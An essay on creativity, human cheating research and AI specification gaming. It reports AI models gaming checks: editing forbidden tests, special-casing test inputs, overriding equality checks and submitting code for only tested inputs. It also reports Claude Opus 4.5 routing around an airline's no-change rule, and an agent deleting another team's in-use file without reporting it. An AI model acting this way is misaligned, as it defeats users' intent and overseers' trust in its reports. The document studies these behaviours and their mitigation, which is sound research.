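The puzzle III = III + III is hard only for somebody who knows what equations usually look like. In *MathSticks*, Ji, Tan and colleagues (2025) created matchstick puzzles for testing AI models, using ordinary digits instead of Roman numerals. Their program tried every legal move of one or two sticks, checked the arithmetic, and found about 1.4 million false equations that have a solution. It never reached an impasse, because it tried changing a plus sign to a minus sign just as it tried every other legal move.

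Evolutionary algorithms resemble this program in having no assumptions to overcome. Sims's algorithm, for example, could breed creatures that fell over without first dropping an assumption that they would stay upright. An evolved exploit therefore isn't an example of constraint relaxation in Ohlsson's sense, at least not by the algorithm. This is what we should expect if Luke and Cronin are right that people need transformation partly to get around their own biases.

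Programs can also be constrained by how their designers represent the problem. The MathSticks program treats the equals sign as fixed, and it can change an operator only by adding or removing the upright stick of the plus sign. It can therefore never turn a plus sign into an equals sign, though anybody with real matches could. A person might question the restriction after enough failures, but the program has no way to do so.

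The people who relax a constraint are usually the designers, after they see the exploit. Chu and colleagues in effect faced an insight problem when black dots reappeared on a roof that CycleGAN's map showed as plain grey. Nobody could explain the dots' return while assuming that the map contained only what people could see in it. Chunk decomposition offers a similar explanation for the Lego task. People see a block as a single object, so they naturally treat the height of its bottom face as the height of the block, but the reward depended only on the face.

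Nasvytis and Fan's participants improved a lot with practice on one type of puzzle, but that practice hardly helped them with other types. Similarly, a designer who has seen a creature fall over may think of falling next time and still overlook a bug in the test environment. This is speculative, since nobody in these experiments was designing an objective.

### The answer the puzzle-setter wanted

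Insight problems also differ from exploits in whether the person who set the problem wants the answer. Dropping a constraint to reach III = III = III may surprise the solver, but Knoblich and colleagues had chosen that answer in advance and wanted solvers to find it. A designer who sees an exploit usually wants to get rid of it.

But puzzle-setters don't accept every unexpected answer. A participant could take a stick from the VII in VI = VII + I and lay it across the equals sign, making VI ≠ VI + I. The statement is true, and only one stick has moved. The same trick would solve most of the other puzzles with hardly any thought about the numbers. Knoblich and colleagues say that each puzzle has a unique solution, so they evidently would not have accepted this one. They did close a similar loophole by ruling that a slanted stick can't stand for I.

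The participant who thinks of the ≠ sign and the one who finds III = III = III have both dropped the operator constraint. Constraint relaxation can explain how they thought of their answers, but it gives no reason to accept one and reject the other. To choose between them, we have to ask whether the task needed the constraint. The experimenters wanted people to rearrange an equation, and turning it into an inequality avoids that.

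A loophole that is harder to dismiss lets three lines cover all the dots in the nine-dot problem. As *Learning Critical Testing Literacy Through Puzzles* points out, dots have some width, and the lines need not go through their centres. Suppose the dots are one centimetre apart and each has a radius of one millimetre. A slightly tilted line can touch the top of the first dot in a row, cross the middle of the second and touch the bottom of the third. It meets a line tilted the other way through the next row about five centimetres from the middle column. A third line covers the last row in the same way. The workshops asked for as few lines as possible, so by that objective three lines are better than four, although somebody who wanted to demonstrate the four-line solution might call this cheating.

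### Do language models inherit human constraints?

Language models learn from what people write, so they may pick up human constraints that an evolutionary algorithm lacks. If so, a language model that found an exploit might have had an assumption to drop.

One likely source of unstated constraints is functional fixedness, the tendency to see only an object's usual use. In a problem by the psychologist Karl Duncker, people have to attach a candle to a wall using matches and a box of tacks. Many don't think of emptying the box and tacking it to the wall as a shelf, because they see it as a container. Chimpanzees also often fail to find new uses for tools, according to *Trapped by Expectations* (2025).

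Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, asked people and models to choose a substitute for a missing tool. For example, a saucepan is a better substitute for a hammer than a screwdriver is, though people associate screwdrivers with hammers. A hundred people chose correctly about 86 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o did 12 to 14 percentage points worse when it had to answer immediately, but reached 85 percent when the instructions told it to evaluate each object first. If the model had something like functional fixedness, a little reasoning overcame it. The test was also easier than Duncker's, because the saucepan was one of four listed options, so nobody had to think of it.

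*CreativityBench* (2026) required more detailed answers from ten newer models. The models often picked a plausible object but failed to identify which part would do the job and how. This failure looks more like a gap in their understanding of physical objects than a fixed idea of what the objects are for.

MathSticks is closer to the original matchstick experiments, because some of its puzzles require changing a sign and others don't. Given the equation as text, OpenAI's o3 solved 51 percent of the puzzles that required a sign change and 65 percent of the rest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39 and 49 percent, respectively. Ji and colleagues conclude that models are biased towards changing digits, as we would expect if they had inherited the operator constraint. But two of the weakest models did slightly better when the sign had to change. Three adults also took the test and averaged 92 percent,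 but their scores aren't broken down by whether the sign had to change. The models are now well over a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

Models may also get stuck on familiar methods, as people do. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that this happens because a model predicts each word from the preceding text, so its first ideas can restrict later ones, much as people's first ideas do. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) altered well-known problems such as the Tower of Hanoi and found that advanced models, including o3, fell back on the familiar solution even when they had understood the new conditions. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes similar failures on altered puzzles. The resemblance to human insight problems is only partial, because these models ignored stated conditions, whereas people who fail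 at III = III + III obey a rule that nobody gave them.

A more direct test was inconclusive. Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, gave three older models sums like 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, which they could solve by ignoring the sevens and adding 5 and 9. The models did not take more steps after first seeing sums without this shortcut, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?. Haq and colleagues still conclude that the models were stuck in a habit, because they took three steps instead of one when told to reason step by step. But that instruction could explain the extra steps, and each condition had only six problems.

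In other cases, models lack a constraint that people take for granted. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) asked seven models whether someone who needs their car cleaned should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six versions of the question. Hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model towards driving, so the short distance seems to have outweighed the purpose of the trip. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) describes the same mistake in Gemini and DeepSeek. The result depends heavily on the prompt, though. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that one method of structuring the question gave 100 percent correct answers in a ten-line prompt, but only 0 to 30 percent in a 60-line prompt.

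The car-wash mistake resembles specification gaming in that the answer fits the wording of the question but defeats its purpose. Nobody would call it creative to walk to a car wash without a car, though, so lacking a constraint is not enough for creativity. The missing constraint may explain why an optimizer's solution surprises us, but any credit the solution deserves must come from something else, such as how precisely the CoastRunners boat timed its laps.

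A language model's written reasoning may sometimes indicate whether it had a constraint to drop. The model discussed earlier that was asked to fix a program wrote that the user probably wanted code for all inputs, then submitted code that returned only the five tested answers. If its words reflect what guided it, this model had the relevant constraint, unlike Sims's algorithm. A person who solves III = III + III discovers that a supposed rule was never part of the task, but the model broke a rule that it had good reason to think was part of the task.

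## Whether creative people break more rules

Someone who turns III = III + III into III = III = III breaks only a rule they had assumed. Psychologists have also asked whether creative people are more willing to break rules they know apply to them. If so, inventiveness and cheating might share a source in people, much as Dharna and colleagues think breakthroughs and exploits do in optimizers.

The best-known evidence comes from two papers by Francesca Gino, then a professor at Harvard Business School. A journal has retracted one, and there are good reasons to be cautious about the other.

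### Creativity that is meant to harm

In 2008 the psychologists David Cropley, James Kaufman and Arthur Cropley wrote about terrorism and crime as examples of malevolent creativity, meaning creativity intended to harm others. The definition includes someone who invents a way to poison a river but excludes a chemist whose new pesticide unexpectedly poisons one.

Researchers measure malevolent creativity in two main ways. They use questionnaires to ask people how often they think up new ways to hurt, trick or lie to others. They also describe a provocation to participants, such as a colleague taking credit for their work, and ask for as many ideas for revenge as possible. Raters then judge how original and how harmful those ideas are.

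These measures combine inventiveness with a willingness to harm. A kind but very inventive person may get a low score, so we can learn little about creativity in general from a link between high scores and aggression. The concept also doesn't fit most exploits. Nobody meant the CoastRunners boat to harm anyone, for example. Experiments on ordinary cheating are more relevant because they measure creativity and rule-breaking separately.

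### Gino and Ariely's experiments

Gino and Ariely (2012), in *The Dark Side of Creativity*, report five experiments with 620 people in total, in which participants could earn more money by cheating. In some experiments, participants reported how creative they were, using a list of adjectives, a list of creative activities and a short questionnaire. In others, participants made sentences out of scrambled words, and half the participants got many sentences with words like "original" and "ingenious", which were meant to put them in a creative frame of mind.

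| Participants | Source of creativity | Opportunity to cheat | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 students | Questionnaires | Dots, number puzzles and a quiz | People with higher creativity scores cheated more on all three |
| 111 students | Scrambled sentences | Number puzzles | 49 percent cheated after creative words, 27 percent after neutral ones |
| 145 people | Scrambled sentences | Die roll | Creative words led to higher reported rolls, mainly when people had no ready excuse |
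| 159 people | Questionnaires | Die roll | People with higher creativity scores reported higher rolls, especially without a ready excuse |
| 108 students | Both | Number puzzles | Creative words increased cheating only among people with low creativity scores |

In the number puzzles, people had five minutes to find two numbers that add up to 10 in each of 20 grids. They then put their worksheets in a recycling box and reported their own scores, and were paid 25 cents for each grid they said they had solved. The experimenters had secretly marked the sheets so they could check the reported scores.

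In the first experiment, the correlations between the creativity scores and cheating ranged from 0.23 to 0.53. A correlation of 0.3 means roughly that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher creativity score cheats more about 60 percent of the time. Scores on two intelligence tests did not predict cheating. Gino and Ariely also surveyed 99 employees of an advertising agency, and those whose jobs required more creativity said they were more likely to do things like inflate an expense report.

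Gino and Ariely think that people want to profit from cheating but also want to go on thinking of themselves as honest. They think creative people can do both more easily because they are better at inventing excuses. In the die experiments that tested this, people rolled a die in private and received a dollar for each point they reported. Some rolled once, while others rolled several times but had to report only the first roll. Somebody who rolls a two and then a six has a ready excuse for reporting the six. If creative people supply their own excuses, a ready excuse should make less difference to them, which is what Gino and Ariely found.

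The evidence for this explanation is thin even if we take the data at face value. The crucial results in the two die experiments had *p*-values of about 0.046 and 0.04, only just below the conventional cutoff of 0.05. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. A simpler explanation is that nobody can report more than a six, so a group that already exaggerates a lot has less room to exaggerate more when given an excuse.

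The questionnaires may also be unreliable, because someone who exaggerates a puzzle score for money may exaggerate how inventive they are. Gino and Ariely partly address this by showing that people who described themselves as creative did better on a word-association test, even after controlling for narcissism. But they used the self-descriptions rather than the test scores to predict the die rolls people reported.

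### A human version of a faulty reward

The dots task in the first experiment closely resembles specification gaming. In each trial, 20 dots appeared for one second in a square with a diagonal line through it, and participants had to say which side of the line had more. They earned half a cent for answering "left" and five cents for answering "right", whether or not the answer was correct. Over 200 trials, a person could earn $10 by always pressing "right". If the right side had more dots in half the trials, a perfectly accurate person would earn $5.50.

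Like the CoastRunners score, the payment rewarded something other than what the instructions asked for. Participants chose "right" in about 72 of the 100 trials where the answer was hard to see, and people with higher creativity scores did so more often. (Gino and Ariely acknowledge that some may sincerely have seen more dots on the side that paid better.)

But the participants did not have to discover this loophole, because they could see what each answer paid. The other tasks didn't require imagination either, since participants could cheat by writing down a bigger number. Gino and Ariely acknowledge this limitation. They suggest that creativity might encourage dishonesty by helping people find loopholes, as when lawyers comply with the wording of a regulation while defeating its purpose, or by helping people justify what they do. They studied only justification. Their experiments therefore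 don't show whether creative people are better at finding exploits, the ability most relevant to comparing them with optimizers.

### The retracted paper

Gino and Wiltermuth (2014) claimed that the effect also runs the other way, and that cheating makes people more creative. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dishonesty and Creativity* described the proposed reason at the time, which was that people who have lied about one task feel less bound by conventional rules when they start the next. If this were true, it would be a striking link between breaking rules and having new ideas.

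In the fourth of the paper's five studies, 178 people had a chance to cheat on a virtual coin toss and then listed as many creative uses for a newspaper as they could in a minute. According to the paper, the cheaters thought of 8.3 uses on average and the others 6.5. Even if the data were sound, this would not show that cheating made people more creative, because they chose whether to cheat, and creative people might have cheated more.

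Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2023) concluded in *Data Falsificada (Part 3)*, a post on their blog about research methods, that somebody had changed some of the data after sorting the spreadsheet. The rows were sorted by whether people cheated and then by how many uses they listed. All 135 non-cheaters were in order, but 13 of the 43 cheaters were not. For example, a row with 13 uses came between a row with 4 and a row with 5. When Simonsohn and colleagues replaced each out-of-order number with one that fitted its position, the cheaters' average fell to about 7 and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

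They also checked whether changing any 13 cheaters' numbers would have had this effect by applying the same reductions to 13 randomly chosen cheaters, a million times. Almost none of these changes made the two groups' results as similar as correcting the 13 suspicious rows did. This is strong evidence that they had found the right rows.

*Psychological Science* retracted the paper in July 2023 at Harvard's request (Fortune, 2023). According to The Harvard Crimson, Harvard's retraction requests described discrepancies between the data Gino had posted and the original data. Simonsohn and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, none of Gino's co-authors helped collect the data in the studies they examined.

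Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. Gino denies Harvard's allegations of data fabrication, calling them "false and unfounded" in an affidavit quoted by Simonsohn (2026) in *Metadata Falsificada*. She sued the university in 2023, but in November 2026 a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight claims, as Chavez (2026) reports in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*. Gino has since asked the judge to reconsider the breach-of-contract claim, according to Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*.

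### The standing of the 2012 paper

The journal that published Gino and Ariely's paper on creativity does not appear to have retracted it. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) lists two retractions for Ariely as of September 2026, and this paper is not one of them. Harvard asked the same journal to retract a later paper by Gino about professional networking.

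Both retractions still affect how much we should trust the paper. The retracted papers are a different 2012 paper on dishonesty, which Ariely and Gino wrote with others, and a 2002 paper on deadlines. In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledges serious anomalies in the data for the deadlines paper and says the surviving records can't explain them. Retraction Watch also reports that in 2024 a journal published an expression of concern about whether the results of a 2008 paper by Ariely could be replicated. Gino and Ariely took their number puzzles from that paper.

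None of this shows that anything is wrong with the creativity data. According to the encyclopedia article *Dan Ariely*, Ariely says a Duke University investigation found no evidence that he knowingly used false data in the retracted dishonesty paper. But readers of any psychology experiment have to take a good deal on trust, and the authors' record makes that harder here. It is sensible to give the paper little weight unless other researchers find the same thing.

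### What other researchers have found

In *Creative thinking does not promote dishonesty*, Reis, Pfister and colleagues (2023) ran a larger, preregistered experiment with 450 people split into three equal groups. One group listed unusual uses for a pen and a bottle, another looked for a word that links three others, and the third sorted labels by a simple rule. Before and after the task, everyone played a game in which they thought of a number from 1 to 8 and then saw a random number on the screen. They earned 50 pence if they said the numbers matched, and nobody could check whether they were telling the truth.

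Honest players should report a match one time in eight. If a share *q* of people lie whenever their number doesn't match, the share who report a match is

1/8 + (7/8)*q*.

Reis and colleagues' regression implies that about 27 percent of people claimed a match before the tasks and about 48 percent afterwards. By this formula, *q* rose from about a sixth to about two fifths, so people lied much more the second time. Reis and colleagues found no evidence that the increase was larger after the creative tasks than after sorting labels. Scores on a separate test, in which people named ten words as different from one another as possible, also didn't predict who claimed a match.

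The paper's title is more definite than its results justify. Its standard errors give a 95 percent interval of about 0.6 to 2.0 for the factor by which the creative tasks multiplied the odds of claiming a match, compared with sorting. Gino and Ariely's scrambled sentences multiplied the odds of cheating by about 2.6. The two tasks measure lying differently, so the comparison is rough, but the new result counts against an effect as large as the original and leaves room for a smaller one. Reis and colleagues also used different creative tasks, so their study was not an exact replication of the scrambled-sentence experiment. They mention that researchers in other fields have failed to replicate effects obtained with similar sentence puzzles.

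Studies that compare people's usual creativity with their honesty give more support for a link. PsyPost reports that a meta-analysis of 36 studies, *Creativity and unethicality* (Storme, Celik and Myszkowski, 2021), found that more creative people tended to be more unethical, regardless of age, sex or how researchers measured creativity. There were too few studies to examine why. The meta-analysis appeared two years before Gino and Wiltermuth's paper was retracted, so it can count as independent support only if the link remains without Gino's studies.

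Other pooled results are mixed. A meta-analysis of 278 effects from 23 articles found a positive link between ethicality and creativity. In 2021 Izabela Lebuda and colleagues reviewed research on creativity and the "dark triad" of personality traits. They found that creativity had a small positive link with narcissism and with Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), but none with psychopathy. Narcissists may overrate their own creativity, so the link with narcissism could partly reflect how they describe themselves.

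In a 2022 study that Reis and colleagues discuss, Karolina Ścigała and colleagues found that people who considered themselves creative were more likely to claim a match in the number game, whereas people who did well on objective tests of creativity were less likely to. This suggests that how creativity is measured matters a lot, which is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis that found no difference between measures. We would expect this pattern, however, if some people exaggerate both their creativity and their results. Reis and colleagues also cite a study that linked creativity to misconduct at work only among people who did not consider being moral an important part of their identity.

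Together, these results make a weak positive correlation between self-described creativity and dishonesty plausible. They give much less reason to think that creative thinking makes people cheat.

### From people to optimizers

If better research established that creative people cheat more, it might be because they are better at noticing ways to cheat, better at excusing themselves, or less concerned about rules. Only noticing ways to cheat has a clear counterpart in an evolutionary algorithm, and most of these experiments can't measure it because every participant gets the same obvious way to cheat.

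Excuses matter to people because they know they are breaking a rule and want to think well of themselves. Karl Sims's falling creatures had no rule against falling and no self-image to protect. An optimizer doesn't need an excuse to use a loophole unless developers have trained it to follow some norm of honesty. How often it games its objective depends on which loopholes its search can reach and how well they score. Cheating in people depends on willingness as well as opportunity, and a correlation between creativity and cheating doesn't show whether creative people find more opportunities to cheat or are more willing to take them.

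A correlation across people also compares different individuals, whereas Dharna and colleagues make a claim about a single process. Creative people might cheat more because of a third trait, such as a taste for risk, even if making a particular person more creative would not make that person less honest. It would then be a mistake to infer that making an optimizer more inventive must also make it find more exploits.

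A better human comparison would separate the ability to find loopholes from the willingness to break rules. Researchers could give people a set of rules with hidden loopholes, tell them they may use any they find, and test whether those who find the most also do best on ordinary creative problems. Because everyone would have permission, honesty would not affect the result. A positive correlation would not prove anything about evolutionary algorithms, but it would concern the ability people have in mind when they call exploits ingenious.

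Language models are closer to the people in these experiments, because developers train many of them to be honest and to do what users intend. A model that submits code for only the five tested inputs might write that the user only asked for code that passes the tests, which resembles the excuses Gino and Ariely describe. Their theory suggests testing whether a model cheats more when given a ready-made excuse. Researchers would have to test several models, because models differ in how often they cheat. Even if the excuse increased cheating, it might do so by changing what the model treats as the user's request rather than by protecting a self-image. Nobody has shown that a model has a self-image.

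## Whether creative problem solving can be separated from specification gaming

A locksmith who would never break into a house may know just as well as a burglar how to do it. If a language model's ability to find loopholes is similarly separate from its tendency to exploit them, developers could train it to leave loopholes alone without making it worse at finding unexpected solutions. If not, training away each exploit may also make the model somewhat less inventive.

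### Ability and disposition

One position is that finding exploits and finding welcome solutions are the same ability, because both require a system to notice what the rules permit instead of what people usually do. Dharna and colleagues' claim that one optimization process produces both breakthroughs and loopholes lends some support to this position. A system that keeps to what people expect will miss both, so suppressing exploits also makes a system less inventive.

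The rival position is that a system's disposition matters as well as its ability. Ability is what a system can do when it tries, and disposition is what it tends to do when it has several options. A locksmith and a burglar have the same ability but different dispositions. On this view, developers could strengthen a model's disposition to respect designer intent without changing its problem solving.

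This disagreement hardly arises for Karl Sims's evolutionary algorithm, which had nothing that could count as respect for intent. But language models often have information about what people want, and training can make them more or less likely to act on it.

A stronger claim than either is that finding welcome solutions and finding exploits are separate abilities, so a model could be excellent at the first yet unable to do the second even when asked to. Evidence for a separate disposition does not support this claim.

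### An airline's rule about cheap tickets

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published results for Claude Opus 4.5 on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks created by the company Sierra. In the airline tasks, the model must follow the airline's written policy while serving a simulated customer. The policy prohibits changes to basic economy flights, so the grading rubric required the model to refuse if a customer with such a ticket asked for a different flight.

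Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes two ways the model avoided refusing a customer who wanted to change flights. Sometimes it cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted, on the grounds that this wasn't a "modification". At other times it relied on the rules that basic economy passengers could change cabin and that passengers in other cabins could change their flights. It upgraded the ticket and then changed the flight, with the option of downgrading afterwards. Nobody had told the model to look for loopholes, and it kept using them in several versions that Anthropic tested.

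Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* includes some of the model's written reasoning. The model first wrote that the policy clearly ruled out changing the flight. It then cited a clause under which every reservation "can change cabin without changing the flights", noted that this customer did want to change the flights, and considered making the two changes one after the other. The CoastRunners boat came to circle its lagoon in quite a different way. If the written reasoning reflects what guided the model, it worked out the whole sequence from the policy text before acting.

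The benchmark marked the solution as a failure, so the model did not game the benchmark's score. The boat's circuit raised its score, whereas these loopholes lowered the model's. The model did follow the letter of the airline's policy, and it is debatable whether it defeated the policy's purpose. Airlines often restrict their cheapest tickets so that people who need flexibility will pay more. If that was the rule's purpose, a customer who upgrades has done what the airline hoped for, unless they switch back to basic economy afterwards.

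Anthropic gave two rather different verdicts. The system card says the path led to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent" and describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of instructions. The announcement calls the upgrade "insightful (and legitimate)" and an instance of creative problem solving, but adds that in other contexts, finding clever paths around intended constraints could count as reward hacking. A company launching a product has an obvious reason to prefer the kinder description. Still, the verdicts are compatible if "creative" describes how the model found the solution and "reward hacking" describes how the solution relates to what somebody wanted.

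In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the move "munchkining rather than reward hacking", after the role-playing gamers who squeeze every advantage out of the rules. Mowshowitz would expect a human agent to do the same for a customer, unless the airline had told its staff to obey the spirit of the rules. He thinks an airline that dislikes the result should fix the rule. He also reports that Opus 4.5 found the case hard to judge but leaned towards helping the customer, while Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 sided with the airline. The comparison was informal but useful, because a model can judge a loophole described to it without having the ingenuity to find it.

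Anthropic also found that the behaviour disappeared when the policy was reworded to state that its intent was to prevent any path to a modification, not just a direct one. That wording also rules out upgrading first, so a model that followed only the letter of the policy would stop too. The result therefore doesn't show that the model respects a purpose once it knows it. A better test would leave the rule as it was and add the airline's reason for it, for example that the lowest fares are for people whose plans won't change. A model that cancelled and rebooked before reading the reason, but refused afterwards, would be responding to the purpose.

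The case also shows how suppressing exploits could make a model less inventive even if the disposition to exploit is separate from creative ability. After Anthropic corrected the airline tests, Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1 to 87.8 percent, while that of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose from 70 to 77.4 percent. The corrections also fixed faults other than loopholes, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from loopholes. But a developer who trained a model on the original rubric would have penalized it for any solution the rubric's writers had not thought of, including ones the airline might have liked. The model's creative ability could survive this training but be less useful.

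### Tests that no honest program can pass

People can argue about the airline case because nobody knows exactly what the policy was for. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes most of that ambiguity. It uses programming tasks that have a written description and a set of tests, and alters the tests to contradict the description.

Suppose the description specifies a function that doubles a number, and one of the original tests checks that an input of 2 gives 4. In the "one-off" version of the task, that test requires 5 instead. In the "conflicting" version, the original test stays and a new one requires 5 for the same input, so no ordinary function can pass both. The instructions tell the model to follow the description and not to modify the tests. A model that passes must therefore have cheated, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

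The models cheated in four ways:

- They changed the tests, although the instructions forbade it.
- They wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned whatever answer it required.
- They kept a record of earlier calls, so that the function could return 4 the first time and 5 the second.
- They returned an object with its own definition of equality, so that it counted as equal to 4, to 5 and to anything else.

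The last of these methods is clever in much the same way as CycleGAN's hidden signal, while the first takes little ingenuity. On conflicting tasks taken from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods fairly often. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder changed the tests in more than 79 percent of their cheats, although their overall cheating rates were broadly similar. A model's cheating rate is therefore a poor guide to its inventiveness.

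Zhong and colleagues also varied the instructions. On conflicting versions of short programming problems, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time with loose instructions, but only 1 percent of the time when told to stop and explain any faulty test and not to tailor its code to pass. The rate for o3 fell from more than 85 percent to 33 percent. Changing the instructions had no statistically significant effect on how well the models did on the original, solvable tasks.

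This is some of the best evidence for a separate disposition. The same model cheated nearly always or hardly ever depending on a few sentences in its instructions, and its ordinary programming did not measurably suffer. But the strict instructions come close to naming the forbidden behaviour, so they may have ruled out one kind of exploit without making the model follow the intent of tasks more generally. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes a benchmark that can distinguish these two effects. Its tasks contain detectable exploits, and the amount the instructions reveal about them varies, so researchers can see whether an instruction also prevents exploits it doesn't describe.

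The instructions had less effect on the larger software projects, where GPT-5 cheated on 66 percent of conflicting tasks with a looser prompt and 54 percent with a strict one. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and hand an impossible task to a human, GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Some of the cheating apparently occurred because the models' only alternative was to keep failing.

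A model's tendency to cheat varies with the task and the prompt. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.5 never cheated on a set of coding problems on which earlier Claude models had cheated, but it cheated on 55 percent of a set of impossible tasks. A prompt that discouraged cheating reduced this to 35 percent. The same prompt reduced Sonnet 4.5's rate from 53 percent to 20 percent, so two models that cheat about equally often without such an instruction can differ in how far they obey it.

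### Cheating rates in December 2026

Newer models vary even more. The security company Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat while doing ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each scenario five times.

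| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little because the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for Opus 5.5, for instance, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

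Let *f* be the share of runs in which a model finds a way to cheat, and *u* the share of those in which it goes on to use it. The cheating rate is

*r* = *f* × *u*.

GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.008 could come from finding a cheat in 80 percent of runs and using it in 1 percent of those (0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008), or from finding one in only 0.8 percent of runs and using it every time. The tracker records *r* and can't distinguish the two.

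The second explanation is hard to believe because the cheats take little ingenuity. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Any model that can operate a computer can find this shortcut, so one that hardly ever takes it probably checks who needs the file or leaves other people's work alone. The differences in the table are therefore good evidence that models differ in disposition, and that a capable agent need not cheat often.

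The rates for Gray Swan's agents are not evidence that creative problem solving and specification gaming are separate abilities. The agents had no permission to look for exploits, so their rates don't show what they would have found if they had. Similarly, a locksmith's clean record doesn't show that opening a stranger's front door takes a different skill from opening one's own. To show that the abilities are separate, we would need something like what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. In patients with brain injuries, this means that one patient has lost speech but not comprehension, and another has lost comprehension but not speech. The equivalent here would be one model that finds welcome surprises but can't find exploits, even when it has permission and tries hard, and another model with the opposite pattern.

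*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) comes closer to measuring *f* and *u* separately. It scored how well a model could explain a way to exploit an evaluator, from 0 to 5, where 5 meant that another agent could reproduce the exploit from the explanation. It also recorded whether models actually exploited the evaluator. Training models to follow instructions seemed to make them better at understanding the evaluator, while safety behaviour partly kept them from using what they understood. If this holds more widely, a well-behaved model, like the locksmith, has a skill that its low cheating rate doesn't reveal.

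Low rates can also be fragile. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with over 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 percent cheated if the cheat they saw had been accepted. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected", so believing that cheating was allowed can't be the whole explanation. The example also supplied the method, which an agent working alone would have had to find. In the formula, seeing the cheat raised *f* and may also have raised *u*.

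### Does training against exploits make models less inventive?

The one-ability position holds that exploits and good solutions come from the same ability. If that is true, and suppressing exploits works by weakening that ability, then models trained not to cheat should get worse at solving problems. Several experiments from 2026 found no sign of such a decline, at least for ordinary problems.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained small language models to write programs in an environment where they could tamper with their evaluator. It reports that changing the training method greatly reduced cheating in two such models and restored their ability to write correct programs. In an environment without the loophole, the methods it compared made no difference to programming ability beyond chance variation. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) used a different method on models that wrote their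 own testing function so that it always reported success. Without the method, one model paired such a function with an incorrect solution in 49.8 percent of its responses. The method suppressed this behavior and preserved the accuracy gains from reinforcement learning.

Learning to cheat can make a model worse at solving problems, which is the harm that the one-ability position expects from learning not to cheat. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), a model trained on mathematics problems without a loophole solved 48.4 percent of them. A model trained on prompts that contained a loophole truly solved only 5.7 percent, because it had learned to rely on the loophole. Using a detector to discourage this during training restored much of the lost accuracy, but not all of it.

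Suppression has also worked without further training. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), the researchers described to a model three ways to fool the grader of a programming problem and told it not to use them. The model still wrote code for one of these exploits in 24 of 64 responses. When they steered the model, adjusting its internal activity as it ran, a reviewing model found no such code at any of the five strengths they tried. They caution that this doesn't prove the model had stopped all forms of cheating or that it solved the problems.

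These results count against the idea that cheating and competence rise and fall together. But people who call an exploit inventive mean something other than skill at standard programming problems, which have known solutions that a model can find by methods thousands of programmers have used. The exploits were also fairly crude, and in the steering experiment the instructions revealed them. A model could stop trying strange approaches and still score as well as before on all of these tests.

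A fair test would need problems whose best solution is unexpected but acceptable, such as the movement a robot arm used to force open its disabled gripper. Researchers could give these problems to a model before and after training it not to cheat. If the trained model found fewer of the solutions, they could tell it that unusual methods were allowed and test it again. If its score recovered, that would mean the training had made it cautious, while a score that stayed low would suggest that it had lost some ability. The researchers would also have to check the solutions closely, because models cheat on tests of ability too. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

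### Rules that may change and rules that may not

The division between fixed requirements and changeable rules in *Universe of Thoughts* offers a way to build the separation into the search itself. If *P* is the problem, *H* the requirements and *R* the changeable rules, the permitted solutions are

*S*(*P*, *H*, *R*) = all solutions that address *P* and satisfy both *H* and *R*.

A transformational search replaces *R* with different rules, *R′*, and searches *S*(*P*, *H*, *R′*). The model can therefore freely change its assumptions, provided the result still meets the requirements. In principle, this allows creative solutions and excludes exploits.

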